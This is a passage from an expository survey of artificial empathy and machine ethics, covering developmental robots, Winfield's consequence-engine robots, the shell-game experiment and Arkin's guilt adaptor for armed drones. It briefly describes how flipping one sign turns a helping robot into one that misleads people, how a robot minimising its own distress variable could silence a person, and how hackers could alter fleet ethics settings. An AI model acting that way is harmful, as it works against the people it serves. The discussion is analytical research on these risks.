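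The complaint fits several of the older systems. For instance, CARE's rule about visiting the docks was useless outside its treasure hunt. But to show that development solves the problem, researchers would have to move a robot that had learned empathy into a new setting and compare it with a programmed one. Asada's review describes no such comparison.

### From mimicry to schadenfreude

Asada turned de Waal's Russian doll model of empathy into a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent gains more control over *synchronisation*, which means matching its own rhythm or emotional state to something outside itself.

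An infant begins by synchronising with objects, for example by banging a toy in a steady rhythm, and doesn't yet distinguish itself from the world. Soon it also synchronises with people. Asada suggests that copying somebody's movements triggers the emotion that goes with them, producing emotional contagion.

Games such as throwing and catching a ball require *inhibition*, because the infant has to hold back while the caregiver acts. Asada describes this turn-taking as a phase difference of 180 degrees, meaning that the two players are half a cycle apart, whereas two people clapping together have a phase difference of zero. Taking turns helps the infant discover that the caregiver is somebody else. The infant can then develop emotional empathy, in which it shares a feeling and knows whose it is, and cognitive empathy.

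Inhibiting an emotion instead of a movement leads to sympathy and compassion. Nora recognises Tom's disappointment over the letter but regulates her own emotion, so she feels concern for him instead of sharing his disappointment.

The last ability is *switching*, or choosing what to synchronise with. A child uses it to turn from one playmate to another, or to talk into an imaginary phone. With more control, people can observe their own emotions as if they were someone else's. Asada uses this to explain why listeners can enjoy music they hear as sad. People can also synchronise with their own group and against a rival one. If Nora saw Tom as a rival, she would notice his misery and be pleased. Envy and schadenfreude come at the end of the path because they need the most control.

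In Asada's scheme, a more developed agent isn't necessarily kinder. The control that turns shared distress into sympathy can also turn it into schadenfreude, depending on whether the agent counts the other person as one of its group. Nothing in the scheme favours sympathy. Development would give the household robot more ways to react to Tom's creased shirt, but it wouldn't determine how much weight the robot gives his welfare.

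Asada hoped that inhibition and switching would emerge from the earlier stages without anyone adding them, but in 2014 he wrote that no computational model of the whole path existed. The table shows how far the systems in his review had progressed.

| Step | Control over synchronisation | Related system |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry and contagion | Synchronise | A simulated fetus and newborn with 198 muscles, whose movements organise themselves |
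| Telling self from other | Inhibit, to take turns | A robot that learns to imitate as its vision sharpens |
| Emotional empathy | Synchronise, knowing whose feeling it is | A robot that learns from a caregiver's face |
| Cognitive empathy | The same, with perspective-taking | A robot that uses what it has learned about reaching a goal to recognise someone else's attempt |
| Sympathy and compassion | Inhibit the shared emotion | None |
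| Envy and schadenfreude | Switch to a different or opposite emotion | None |

The robot built by Yukie Nagai and colleagues learns to imitate people without being directly programmed to do so. Its vision is blurred at first, so its own movements and a person's look alike, and it links both to the same motor commands. As its vision sharpens, it can tell the two apart but keeps the old links, so seeing a person move still activates the command for making that movement itself. Asada acknowledges that this is imitation of behaviour, not empathy.

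### Learning from a caregiver's face

A baby can't see its own face, so it needs another way to find out that a frown goes with feeling bad. Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, tested one possibility on a robot. Parents often copy and exaggerate their baby's expressions, and so act as a kind of mirror. The robot learned as follows:

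1. Something happens that changes the robot's internal state, such as how pleased it is.
2. The robot shows the facial expression for that state.
3. The caregiver copies or exaggerates the expression.
4. The robot's software uses a camera to sort the caregiver's expression into a category.
5. The program strengthens the link between that category and the robot's current state.

Step 5 uses Hebbian learning, in which a link grows when the two things it connects are active together. In its simplest form,

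increase in link = learning rate × activity of the expression × activity of the state

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the caregiver is clearly frowning (1), and the robot's displeasure is at 0.8. The link grows by 0.08 each time this happens, so after ten times it reaches 0.8. A frown alone can then activate displeasure, which makes the robot frown back. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes reports in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) that, after training, the real robot responded to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and internal states.

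Asada places this robot between emotional contagion and emotional empathy. Contagion seems the better description, because the robot cannot represent that the displeasure is the caregiver's or why the caregiver feels it. In 2012, Asada and colleagues still listed combining the robot with Nagai's work on self and other as a future task.

The designers also built in more than the word "development" suggests. They chose the robot's range of internal states and its facial expressions, and the software used stored information to categorise the caregiver's expressions. The robot learned only the links between these states and expressions.

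### MEI and its battery

Watanabe's robot had internal states that its designers took from psychology. Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno, then at Kyoto University, tied their robot's internal states to its hardware. They named it MEI, for "multimodal emotional intelligence", in *The MEI Robot* (2014).

MEI has two basic states, "flourishing" and "distress", terms borrowed from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), Lim explains that a robot flourishes when its battery and motors work properly and its temperature is normal. A low battery, a hot motor or an overloaded microphone puts it in distress, much as hunger or a wet nappy distresses a baby.

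The robot MEI uses four numbers to describe how people speak and move, which measure speed, intensity, regularity and extent. *Towards expressive musical robots* (2012) had proposed these as a common code for emotion in voices, gestures and music. Lim and Okuno (2015) write in *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers* that sadness tends to be slow, weak and small in all three. The common code helps explain how MEI could express emotions in its gestures and walk after training only on voices.

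In one experiment, caregivers spoke to MEI in motherese, the sing-song speech people use with babies, using comforting tones, which babies hear at about three months, and approving ones, which they hear at about six months. MEI synchronised its voice and movements with the caregiver's while it trained a statistical model for each of its physical states. Afterwards, it associated unfamiliar happy voices with flourishing 90 per cent of the time and sad voices with distress 84 per cent of the time. If it was choosing only between those two states, guessing would have been right half the time. A robot trained on the tones people use to get a baby's attention could also recognise fear in adult voices.

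MEI had heard only baby talk, but it also recognised emotion in adult voices. This partly answers Asada's complaint, since nobody had to write a rule for how a sad adult sounds. But the robot generalised only to a new kind of voice, not to new situations.

A robot whose caregivers comforted it when it was in distress also learned to express distress in a slow, sorrowful way, whereas one whose caregivers scolded it expressed distress with the intense, aggressive patterns of anger.

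When Tom speaks sadly, a trained MEI links his voice to its own low-battery state. This is again closer to contagion than to understanding. That state contains no information about his letter, and the obvious response to it would be for MEI to recharge itself.

It is also unclear why a low battery should count as a feeling. Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger without anyone thinking it feels bad. They suggest sending different problems, such as a low battery or getting stuck, through a central hub that marks them all as negative. They base this hub on the insula, a part of the brain that monitors the body. Yet they accept that programming a list of bad states and matching behaviours would presumably not make a robot feel.

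In their 2026 chapter, Lim and Yalçin think that a robot's history might make its empathy more authentic. They compare it to a theme-park castle, which would be more convincing if skilled craftspeople had built it with 18th-century techniques. The comparison is less helpful for someone who needs a robot's help, because they care more about what the robot will do than how it came to do it. Lim and Yalçin also point out that robots can build on one another's learning, for example by starting from a copy of a trained model. A robot could then have the results of a childhood it never had, which makes it harder to say whose experience would make its empathy authentic.

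### Leonardo

Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT followed Kismet with Leonardo, a robot about 75 centimetres tall with an expressive face and movable arms. In *Learning From and About Others*, Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues wanted Leonardo to progress from copying people's facial expressions to understanding their minds.

Leonardo's developers based the robot's learning on a model of infant imitation by the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore. Leonardo first tried out facial poses, much as a baby babbles, in a simple imitation game with a person. Software tracked 22 points on the person's face, and neural networks translated them into a form the program could relate to Leonardo's own features. The robot could then copy the person's expressions. These results came from a simulated Leonardo because the team was still developing the real robot's motor control.

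Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, in *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing*, used the imitation system to reproduce how babies check a parent's reaction when they are unsure about a new object. Leonardo gets an emotion by imitating the person's face, works out what the person is looking at, and stores the emotion with the memory of that object. Lim and Yalçin describe people teaching it in roughly this way that Cookie Monster was bad and Big Bird was good. Leonardo treats a person's alarm as useful information about the object, but this isn't concern for the person.

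Leonardo could also work out what a person could see. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) describes a program that uses the robot's own systems for perception, belief and action to simulate someone else's. Her group tested it on four deliberately ambiguous tasks with foam blocks. In one task, a teacher put pegs into all the blocks with holes except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher but not from the learner. A learner who considered the teacher's viewpoint would see that the rule was probably to fill every block that had holes, but one who ignored it might conclude that the rule excluded the blue block.

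The researchers gave the same tasks to 41 people. Twenty watched a teacher sitting opposite them, and 21 saw pictures of the blocks without a teacher. On every task, the simulated robot's preferred rules matched the first group's most popular choices when perspective-taking was on, and the second group's when it was off. The two groups also answered in different ways, one by arranging blocks and the other by choosing pictures, which could explain some of the difference between them. The match with the robot is still impressive, though it concerns what people can see rather than what they feel.

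Asada would probably not regard this ability as developmental, because its designers built in the calculation that converts the robot's view into the person's. He calls geometric reconstruction the conventional engineering solution, and doubts that children could do it that precisely at 18 to 24 months, when they are starting to understand that other people see different things. He would prefer a robot to learn by pursuing the same goals as a caregiver and seeing the same actions from different angles.

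### Are people born with a matching mechanism?

Asada and Breazeal drew on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do so. These cells seemed to be a ready-made link between self and other. Breazeal and colleagues also relied on Meltzoff's reports that babies as young as 42 minutes old could copy facial expressions, which suggested that part of the link was inborn.

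Researchers have challenged both ideas. Asada and colleagues themselves warned against "undue expectations" of mirror neurons, citing Gregory Hickok's 2009 critique of the theory that these cells explain how monkeys and people understand actions. Asada also says researchers disagree about whether the human mirror system responds to movements without a goal, which apparently don't activate the monkeys' system.

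Heyes argues that people learn to match one another's emotions. She cites a study that tested more than 100 babies at four ages between one and nine weeks for imitation of 11 gestures, and found no evidence that newborns imitate. Newborns do cry when they hear other newborns cry, but Heyes thinks they have learned to associate the sound with distress by hearing themselves cry. They cry less at the cries of older babies, which sound different. In one study they cried most at recordings of their own cries, but in another they cried less at their own than at other newborns'. Heyes attributes the second result to the novelty of the other babies' cries. The evidence from crying is suggestive but not decisive.

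Experiments that change people's responses support Heyes's view more directly. In a 1982 study, Englis and colleagues paired the sight of another person in distress with a pleasant experience for the observer. After only 16 trials, observers' faces and bodily reactions showed indifference or even something like envy or sadism.

Heyes cites Watanabe's robot and MEI as a proof of principle because both acquired matching responses through ordinary associative learning. The dispute over inborn matching is therefore less of a problem for them than for Leonardo, whose model of imitation assumes some innate knowledge of faces. But the robots show only that a machine can learn this way when its designers supply the basic states, not that babies do.

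If Heyes is right, the quality of a robot's empathy would depend on how its caregiver responded to it. For example, a caregiver who laughed whenever Watanabe's robot was displeased would teach it to be displeased by laughter.

### Artificial pain

In 2012, Asada and colleagues named pain as a challenge for future robots. In 2019, Asada made it the starting point for a much larger hypothesis. Asada, in *Artificial Pain*, sets out six steps:

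1. Give robots a nervous system with which they can feel pain.
2. Let them develop a mirror neuron system, so that they may feel pain in others.
3. Contagion, empathy and sympathy then develop.
4. A basic morality emerges.
5. Robots become moral agents, and people may owe them moral treatment too.
6. Society considers a legal system for robots.

Asada's group had built a component for the first step, a soft touch sensor with a magnetic disc in silicone rubber and four flat coils. Pressure moves the disc, which changes the coils' electrical properties, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a sharper signal than a rubbing finger, so the sensor can distinguish hard contact from soft.

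In people, one set of pathways carries information about a pain's location, strength and type, while another produces the distress that makes them want it to stop. The sensor provides some of the information but none of the distress. Asada lists connecting the two as an unsolved problem, along with recalling a past pain when someone else is hurt and choosing an action that would help. He calls the part of the hypothesis about moral behaviour a "story of fantasy".

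Suppose engineers solved these problems, and the robot saw Tom hit his thumb with a hammer. In Asada's account, the robot would share Tom's pain, remember a similar injury of its own and act to reduce his pain. But like Batson's distressed volunteers, the robot could escape the shared pain without helping. It could turn its camera away. Even if it kept watching, it might choose the wrong remedy from memory, such as replacing the damaged part, which would not help Tom's thumb.

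Asada and colleagues' own example from 2012 suggests that sharing pain can interfere with helping. Doctors can infer a patient's distress and operate to relieve it, but they often find it hard to operate on their own children. Heyes cites a study in which doctors' brains responded less than other people's to the sight of pain, a difference that appeared within about a tenth of a second. This weaker automatic response evidently doesn't stop doctors from helping.

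A defender of artificial pain could reply that a robot without it would never really understand what suffering is like. Lim and Yalçin suggest that a person might ask how a robot could understand their feelings if it had never felt them itself. Pain might improve a robot's understanding without making it more willing to help.

Lim and Yalçin object that building a robot that feels pain could amount to inflicting pain on it. They ask whether this is necessary and whether the benefit would justify the harm. Asada also thought that such robots might deserve moral treatment, but he raised this as a question for ethics and law once the robots existed, not as a reason to avoid building them. The objection applies only if the robot feels something. If it doesn't, nobody has wronged it, but it also lacks the shared feeling that was supposed to make its empathy authentic. Copying trained robots would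 make the objection more serious, since each copy might also be able to suffer.

Their warning that a robot might turn on the source of its pain applies even if the robot feels nothing, because a program that only tries to lower a number called "pain" has the same incentive. The trigger could be ordinary. MEI associated most sad voices with its own distress, although it didn't try to reduce that distress. A similar robot that tried to minimise its distress could do so by comforting a crying person, but also by leaving the room or making the person be quiet.

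## Robots that simulate consequences before acting

A robot that helps people only to lower its own distress may find an easier way to lower it. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, took part in building robots that had no distress to lower. Their software predicted what each possible action would do to a person nearby, then favoured whatever left that person safest. (Other researchers in machine ethics relied more on explicit moral rules, or on a counterpart of guilt.)

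Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, introduces the idea with the example of someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement because they aren't looking. A passer-by who stops them must be a decent person and also foresee the fall.

### A simulator inside the robot

Winfield calls the part that does the foreseeing a *consequence engine*. It is a robot simulator, the kind of program engineers use to try out code before they put it on a real machine, but it runs while the robot is working. It contains a model of the surroundings, models of the robot and of others nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's controller, the program that normally chooses its actions. The engine works in a loop:

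1. It sets up the simulation to match the current positions and movements of the robot and everyone else.
2. It simulates one action the robot could take next.
3. It scores the result for the robot and for each person, from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).
4. Once it has tried every action, a short rule compares the scores and steers the controller's choice.

The robot in Winfield, Blum and Liu's *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) repeated this loop every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds before the next round. It simulated each action for 10 seconds, which left time to test about 30 actions.

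### When a collision is the best action

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with an example that has only four actions. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole that only the robot can detect.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
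| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

Under the rule, the robot first compares the person's danger scores. If they were the same for every action, it would choose among the actions that were safe for itself. Here they differ, so it must take the action least dangerous to the person, which is to go ahead right and bump into them at low speed. A robot that considered only its own safety, or one with a simple ban on touching people, would stand still or turn left.

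This resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues don't claim that an ethicist would therefore consider the robot ethical.

The rule doesn't weigh the benefit to the person against the danger to the robot. Bumping into the person raises the robot's danger by 4 points and lowers the person's by 6. If the rule gave the person's welfare a weight *w*, as in the example of the creased shirt, helping would be worth 6*w* − 4, and the robot would help if *w* was above two thirds. But under the published rule, the robot would also accept a danger of 10 to itself to reduce the person's danger from 10 to 9, which most people would think isn't worth losing a robot for.

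### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One, the A-robot (named after Asimov), had the engine, and another, the H-robot, stood in for a human. The H-robot could not detect the "hole", a square of floor 60 centimetres across, and drove straight towards it, swerving only to avoid obstacles.

On its own, the A-robot always avoided the hole and reached its destination. With the H-robot present, the A-robot left its route as soon as the simulation showed the H-robot falling in, drove into the H-robot's path and made it swerve away. The A-robot then returned to its original route. This worked in every run.

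The set-up made the task easier in several ways. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, the simulator ran on a laptop, and the researchers had programmed the position of the hole in advance. They also replaced the four-action rule with a formula that gave a score to each of about 30 points on the floor. One part of the formula favoured points near the A-robot's destination, and a stronger part favoured points near any robot in danger. The engine predicted the fall itself, but the researchers' formula steered it towards the response. That response also depended on the H-robot getting out of the way, which a person staring at a phone might not do.

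The researchers then added a second H-robot, and both H-robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs the A-robot saved one H-robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In the failed runs, the A-robot had enough time to save one H-robot, but it would start towards one, turn towards the other, and reach neither. It made a fresh decision every half second, and each could be reasonable given the positions at that moment. But it kept no record of the previous decision, so nothing favoured finishing a rescue it had begun. The successes came largely from chance. No two runs began in exactly the same way, and if the engine detected danger to one H-robot slightly earlier, the A-robot sometimes reached it before the other could distract it.

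One remedy is to make the robot remember its first decision and stick to it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, call this just as bad. Their objection is fair if the robot never reconsiders, because it might keep driving towards someone who had already turned away. But the robot could instead keep to its first decision unless the alternative became much better.

Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing which H-robot to save because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person over another, but a weaker reason not to make the robot stick to a choice. Choosing at random between two people in equal danger and keeping to that choice favours neither of them, and would probably have saved one H-robot in most of the 14 failed runs.

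### The humanoid version

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to two NAO humanoid robots. The red robot stood in for the human, and the blue robot had an "Ethical Layer", a separate program that checked its plans before it acted on them. The researchers labelled one of the arena's two possible destinations dangerous.

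The blue robot guessed where the red one was going from the direction of its gaze. It then simulated walking to either destination or to one of three points on the red robot's path. For each option, it calculated the red robot's safety from *d*, its predicted final distance from the danger in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the dangerous spot itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the result was 0.75 or less, the red robot's safety alone determined the option's score. Above that, the score depended on the blue robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying an order. The aim was to reproduce the ranking in Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's survival third. Four experiments tested the ranking:

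| Situation | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous place | Went to the safe place |
| The red robot ordered it to the dangerous place | Obeyed |
| The red robot was walking into danger | Blocked its path, going closer to the danger than the red robot did |
| The same, but with an order to go elsewhere | Blocked its path first, then carried out the order |

The second result shows how much the robot's behavior depends on the ranking. The blue robot walked into danger because someone had told it to, although nobody gained anything. Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws as a convenient test and did not recommend them.

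Blocking someone's path can also be unwelcome if they already know about the danger. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a variation in which the blue robot could call out "danger!" to the other robot. If the other robot replied that it understood, the blue robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on.

The humanoid changed its plan only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This filtered out small differences caused by noise, but it didn't stop the robot from abandoning a rescue it had started. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" because, when two other robots headed for danger at once, it set off towards one and then switched to the other in three of five trials.

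### The shell game

In a shell game, a player guesses which cup hides a ball. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagine a player whose robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups. In their laboratory version, two floor positions served as the cups and a red NAO played the human. A blue NAO, playing Walter, had the right answer and could do nothing, go to either position, or point to either one. Its software assumed the human would go wherever the robot pointed.

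The software predicted where both robots would end up after each action and gave each predicted position a value, close to 1 for the right position and close to 0 for the wrong one. One line of code turned the two values into a score for the action. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint of the paper gives three versions of that line, and the table shows how each made the robot behave.

| Version | Score for an action | If the human was heading for the right position | If the human was heading for the wrong position |
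|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's value | Did nothing | Pointed to the right one |
| Competitive | The robot's own value | Went there itself and blocked the human | Went to the right one and let the human lose |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's value | Pointed to the wrong one | Did nothing |

Suppose the human is heading for the wrong position. The human's value will be about 0 if the robot does nothing and about 1 if it points to the right position. The ethical robot points because 1 is the higher score. The aggressive robot scores doing nothing as 0 and pointing as −1, so it does nothing. This doesn't benefit the robot either, because its score doesn't include its own result.

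All three versions made equally good predictions. A program that can work out how to save somebody from a loss can also work out how to cause one, and which it does depends on how it values the result. In the shell game, the difference was a minus sign in that valuation. Predicting what will happen to other people is therefore separate from caring about it, and de Waal gave a similar warning about perspective-taking.

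That sign was so easy to change because the designers had put everything the robot valued into one line. A robot whose values were spread over many rules, or over the weights of a trained network, would be harder to sabotage. But better prediction would still make any such robot more effective, including a harmful one.

### Is this empathy?

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people predict one another. In *theory theory*, people apply innate or learned rules about how others behave. In *simulation theory*, they put themselves in the other person's position and use their own minds to work out what that person will do. Winfield proposes the consequence engine as a working model of simulation theory.

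The match is only partial. The rescuing robots simulated themselves in detail, with a copy of their own controller, but treated the others as objects that would keep moving in a straight line until they met an obstacle. Winfield describes this as a hybrid of the two theories. The straight-line assumption is good enough for predicting someone who isn't paying attention, but it can fail when the other is attentive. In another experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs, but in the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, both turned into each other's path, and they had to manoeuvre to get past.

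In an experiment on imitation, a robot came closer to working out what another agent wants. It watched another robot take a roundabout route to a destination. If an obstacle had blocked the direct route, the observer copied only the destination. If the direct route had been open, it inferred that the detour was deliberate and copied the detour too.

But none of these robots worked out what anyone felt. Winfield states that they neither have emotions nor model them. Vanderelst and Winfield note that some researchers think mental simulation underlies empathy, and they suggest that a richer model of a person could predict emotions as well. Their model covered only how far the person would be from danger and whether the robot had followed the person's order. It could not represent Tom's disappointment over his rejection letter or his relief.

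The robots therefore had no affective empathy, and they had cognitive empathy only in a loose sense, since they predicted what would happen to someone but not how that person would feel about it. They had something that works like empathic concern, because the A-robot left its route to help even though it matched no emotion. EMMA's software could match another character's emotion closely without doing anything practical for him. The A-robot would have helped even with its voice disconnected or no audience present, so it passes the test for an agent that is moved to help better than any of the agents that expressed sympathy.

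*How to build an ethical robot* (Hutt, 2016) quotes Winfield as calling the robot an "ethical zombie", which behaves ethically because someone programmed it to. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015), the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper agreed that the robot was ethical in a limited sense, because it judged actions by their consequences. A robot that reliably steps in is more useful to a person walking towards a hole than one that only looks worried, but it protects people only from harms that someone has thought to include in its evaluation.

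### What a proof can establish

Repeated tests can't cover every situation a robot might meet. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used *model checking*, in which one program examines every possible run of another to check whether a stated property always holds. This requires a limited number of situations, so they rebuilt the rescue experiment on a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the middle and two simulated people who might step towards it.

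They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. But they did prove that a person would not fall if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

One of the two people never fell into the hole, but the other did with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until they had moved, and its own first move always took it to a far corner, from which the hole blocked its way to the second person. The figure reflects this crude grid and is weak evidence about real robots. It does illustrate a wider limit that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so a robot could choose a harmless move that leaves it with only bad options.

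The researchers also checked the engine without an environment, giving it four abstract actions with every possible combination of outcomes. They proved that it would choose an action that put a person in the hole only if all the other actions did too.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, extended this to the software of a real NAO. They replaced the single score with explicit rules that compared options first by the danger to the person, then by the robot's objective, then by the danger to the robot. This made the reasoning easier to verify and easier for people to follow in the robot's log of its decisions. They describe the result as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. They accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, only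 that it acts for the right reasons.

Someone still has to supply those reasons. A researcher could use the same method to prove that the aggressive shell-game robot always chose the worst outcome for the human. Checking the altered code against the original requirements would reveal a changed minus sign, but verification can't stop anyone from altering the code afterward.

### Why Winfield changed his mind

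In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots, provided that laws and oversight prevented misuse. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real robots on which people's safety depends, such as driverless cars. They gave three main reasons:

- A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits users. They cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.
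- If users or engineers can adjust a robot's ethical settings, they may choose harmful ones, by accident or on purpose.
- Hackers could change the settings, perhaps for a whole fleet of cars at once. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this the most serious risk.

Vanderelst and Winfield had earlier seen adjustable settings as an advantage. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), they favoured a separate Ethical Layer because it allowed different settings for different users and was easier to verify. But a small, clearly labelled set of rules is also easier for an attacker to find. Encryption would help, as would checking the rules against a secure server, though a determined hacker might steal the keys. In the Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and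 that he was no longer sure.

He still had these doubts in 2025, as the title of his talk that year shows. In the talk, he said that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world and that none were likely for some years. He considered the ethics of the people who design and use robots a much more pressing concern.

Winfield's talk reverses two common labels in machine ethics. He calls training a machine to behave ethically "top down" and giving it rules "bottom up", so he describes his own robots as bottom-up. In the usual terminology, which Bremner and colleagues follow in a paper Winfield co-wrote, building in rules is top-down and learning is bottom-up, which makes the consequence engine a top-down design.

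The shell game supports Winfield's warning about hacking, but it is weaker evidence for leaving explicit ethical rules out of robots. A driverless car without such a rule still has to predict where pedestrians will go so that it doesn't hit them. Removing the rule would deprive an attacker of a convenient line to edit, but an attacker with enough access could add a line that misuses the predictions. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that cars without explicit ethics are also open to attack, but argue that turning them into weapons would be much harder. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no robot that could predict the human's movements but lacked an ethical rule.

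## Artificial guilt and other moral emotions in machine ethics

Winfield's consequence engine predicted harm and steered a robot to prevent it without any equivalent of emotion. Other researchers doubted that predictions and rules would be enough. Some gave a robot a variable called guilt, and others let simulated feelings influence a robot's moral choices.

### Why rules seemed insufficient

The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen made the case at length in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They restated it with the computer scientist Stan Franklin in a later paper, *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, which compares top-down machines, which follow programmed rules, with bottom-up ones, which learn. A top-down machine needs a great deal of knowledge to apply its rules, including how people think, what each action would lead to, and when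 it has enough information to stop looking. Bottom-up methods could produce good behaviour only in simple cases with the technology of the time. Wallach and colleagues expected that machines would eventually need a hybrid, in which principles constrain learned responses.

They thought that even a hybrid might need "supra-rational" faculties, including emotional intelligence, a sense of self, and a *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. For example, a care robot can't follow a rule against humiliating patients unless it can tell when a patient feels humiliated. This is a good argument for cognitive empathy, but a robot could recognise humiliation without having any emotions. Wallach, Allen and Franklin later made the stronger claim, in *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), that some moral decisions require the ability to empathise with pain and suffering.

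### A robot that loses its weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin used emotion differently, to change a robot's behaviour after it had done harm. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype for armed military robots that choose their own targets. It works alongside an "ethical governor", which blocks any planned attack that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules. The adaptor deals with attacks that the governor allowed but that did more damage than expected.

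Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain why they began with guilt. Psychologists distinguish it from shame because it condemns a particular act instead of the whole person, and so gives people a reason to act differently next time. The adaptor works as follows:

1. Before firing, the robot estimates the deaths and damage the attack will cause.
2. Afterwards, it compares this estimate with what its sensors and people on the ground report.
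3. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the guilt variable. Criticism from an operator can also raise it.
4. As guilt passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor deactivates one class of weapon after another, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it deactivates them all.

The robot's guilt level cannot fall during a mission. The robot can regain the use of its weapons only if an operator accepts responsibility or through a review after the mission.

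The amount of guilt comes from a formula that Arkin and colleagues adapted from two psychologists, Smits and De Boeck, who had used it to estimate how likely a person is to feel guilty:

increase in guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the weighted total of the harm, and *θ* is a threshold set for each robot. The factor *a* depends on the mission's military importance. It is 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm produces less guilt when the mission matters more. The demonstration used these weights:

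| Type of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

In a simulated mission of medium importance, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians, but kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Arkin and colleagues count each of the two wrong predictions as an error of one step, and the threshold *θ* plays no part in the example:

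0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The guilt level exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the helicopter has to use missiles against its next target. That attack also kills more noncombatants than predicted, and guilt reaches its maximum of 100. The adaptor then deactivates every weapon, though the helicopter can still carry out reconnaissance.

Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily and warn against using them in real missions, but they illustrate how much depends on the designer. On a mission of high importance, the first attack would have added only 38.5. A single friendly casualty would disarm the helicopter at once. Noncombatant deaths within the permitted number add at most 0.75 each on this mission, so it would take at least 134 of them to disarm it. With these weights, guilt mostly measures how far the robot exceeded what its commanders would tolerate.

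The adaptor also doesn't correct the fault that led to the harm. The first attack gave good evidence that the helicopter's damage estimates were unreliable, but the helicopter kept using them and made the same kind of mistake again. The smaller weapon may have limited the damage. Arkin and colleagues planned a review that could turn such mistakes into new prohibitions, but they had not built it.

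They argue that a robot that lays down its weapons when things go wrong is better than one that doesn't. That seems right, but an engineer could describe the same mechanism as a circuit breaker. They acknowledge that the robot doesn't experience guilt. The variable also doesn't lead the robot to make amends, as guilt often does in people, so it wouldn't make the helicopter call for medical help.

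Arkin and colleagues wanted to include compassion but found few usable models of it. They contend that a robot that obeys the laws of war shows compassion anyway, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. The same reasoning would count any machine that follows a protective rule as compassionate, including a lift that cannot move with its doors open.

### Moral duties with feelings added

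Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn of VU University Amsterdam started with medical ethics, where experts agree more than in most fields. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012), they gave a program three weighted duties: respecting the patient's autonomy (1), avoiding harm (0.74) and doing good (0.52). The program scores an action by multiplying each weight by how well the action serves that duty, from −1 to 1, and adding the results.

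In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because he has an irrational fear of medicines. Trying again to persuade him somewhat disrespects his autonomy (−0.5) but fully serves the other two duties:

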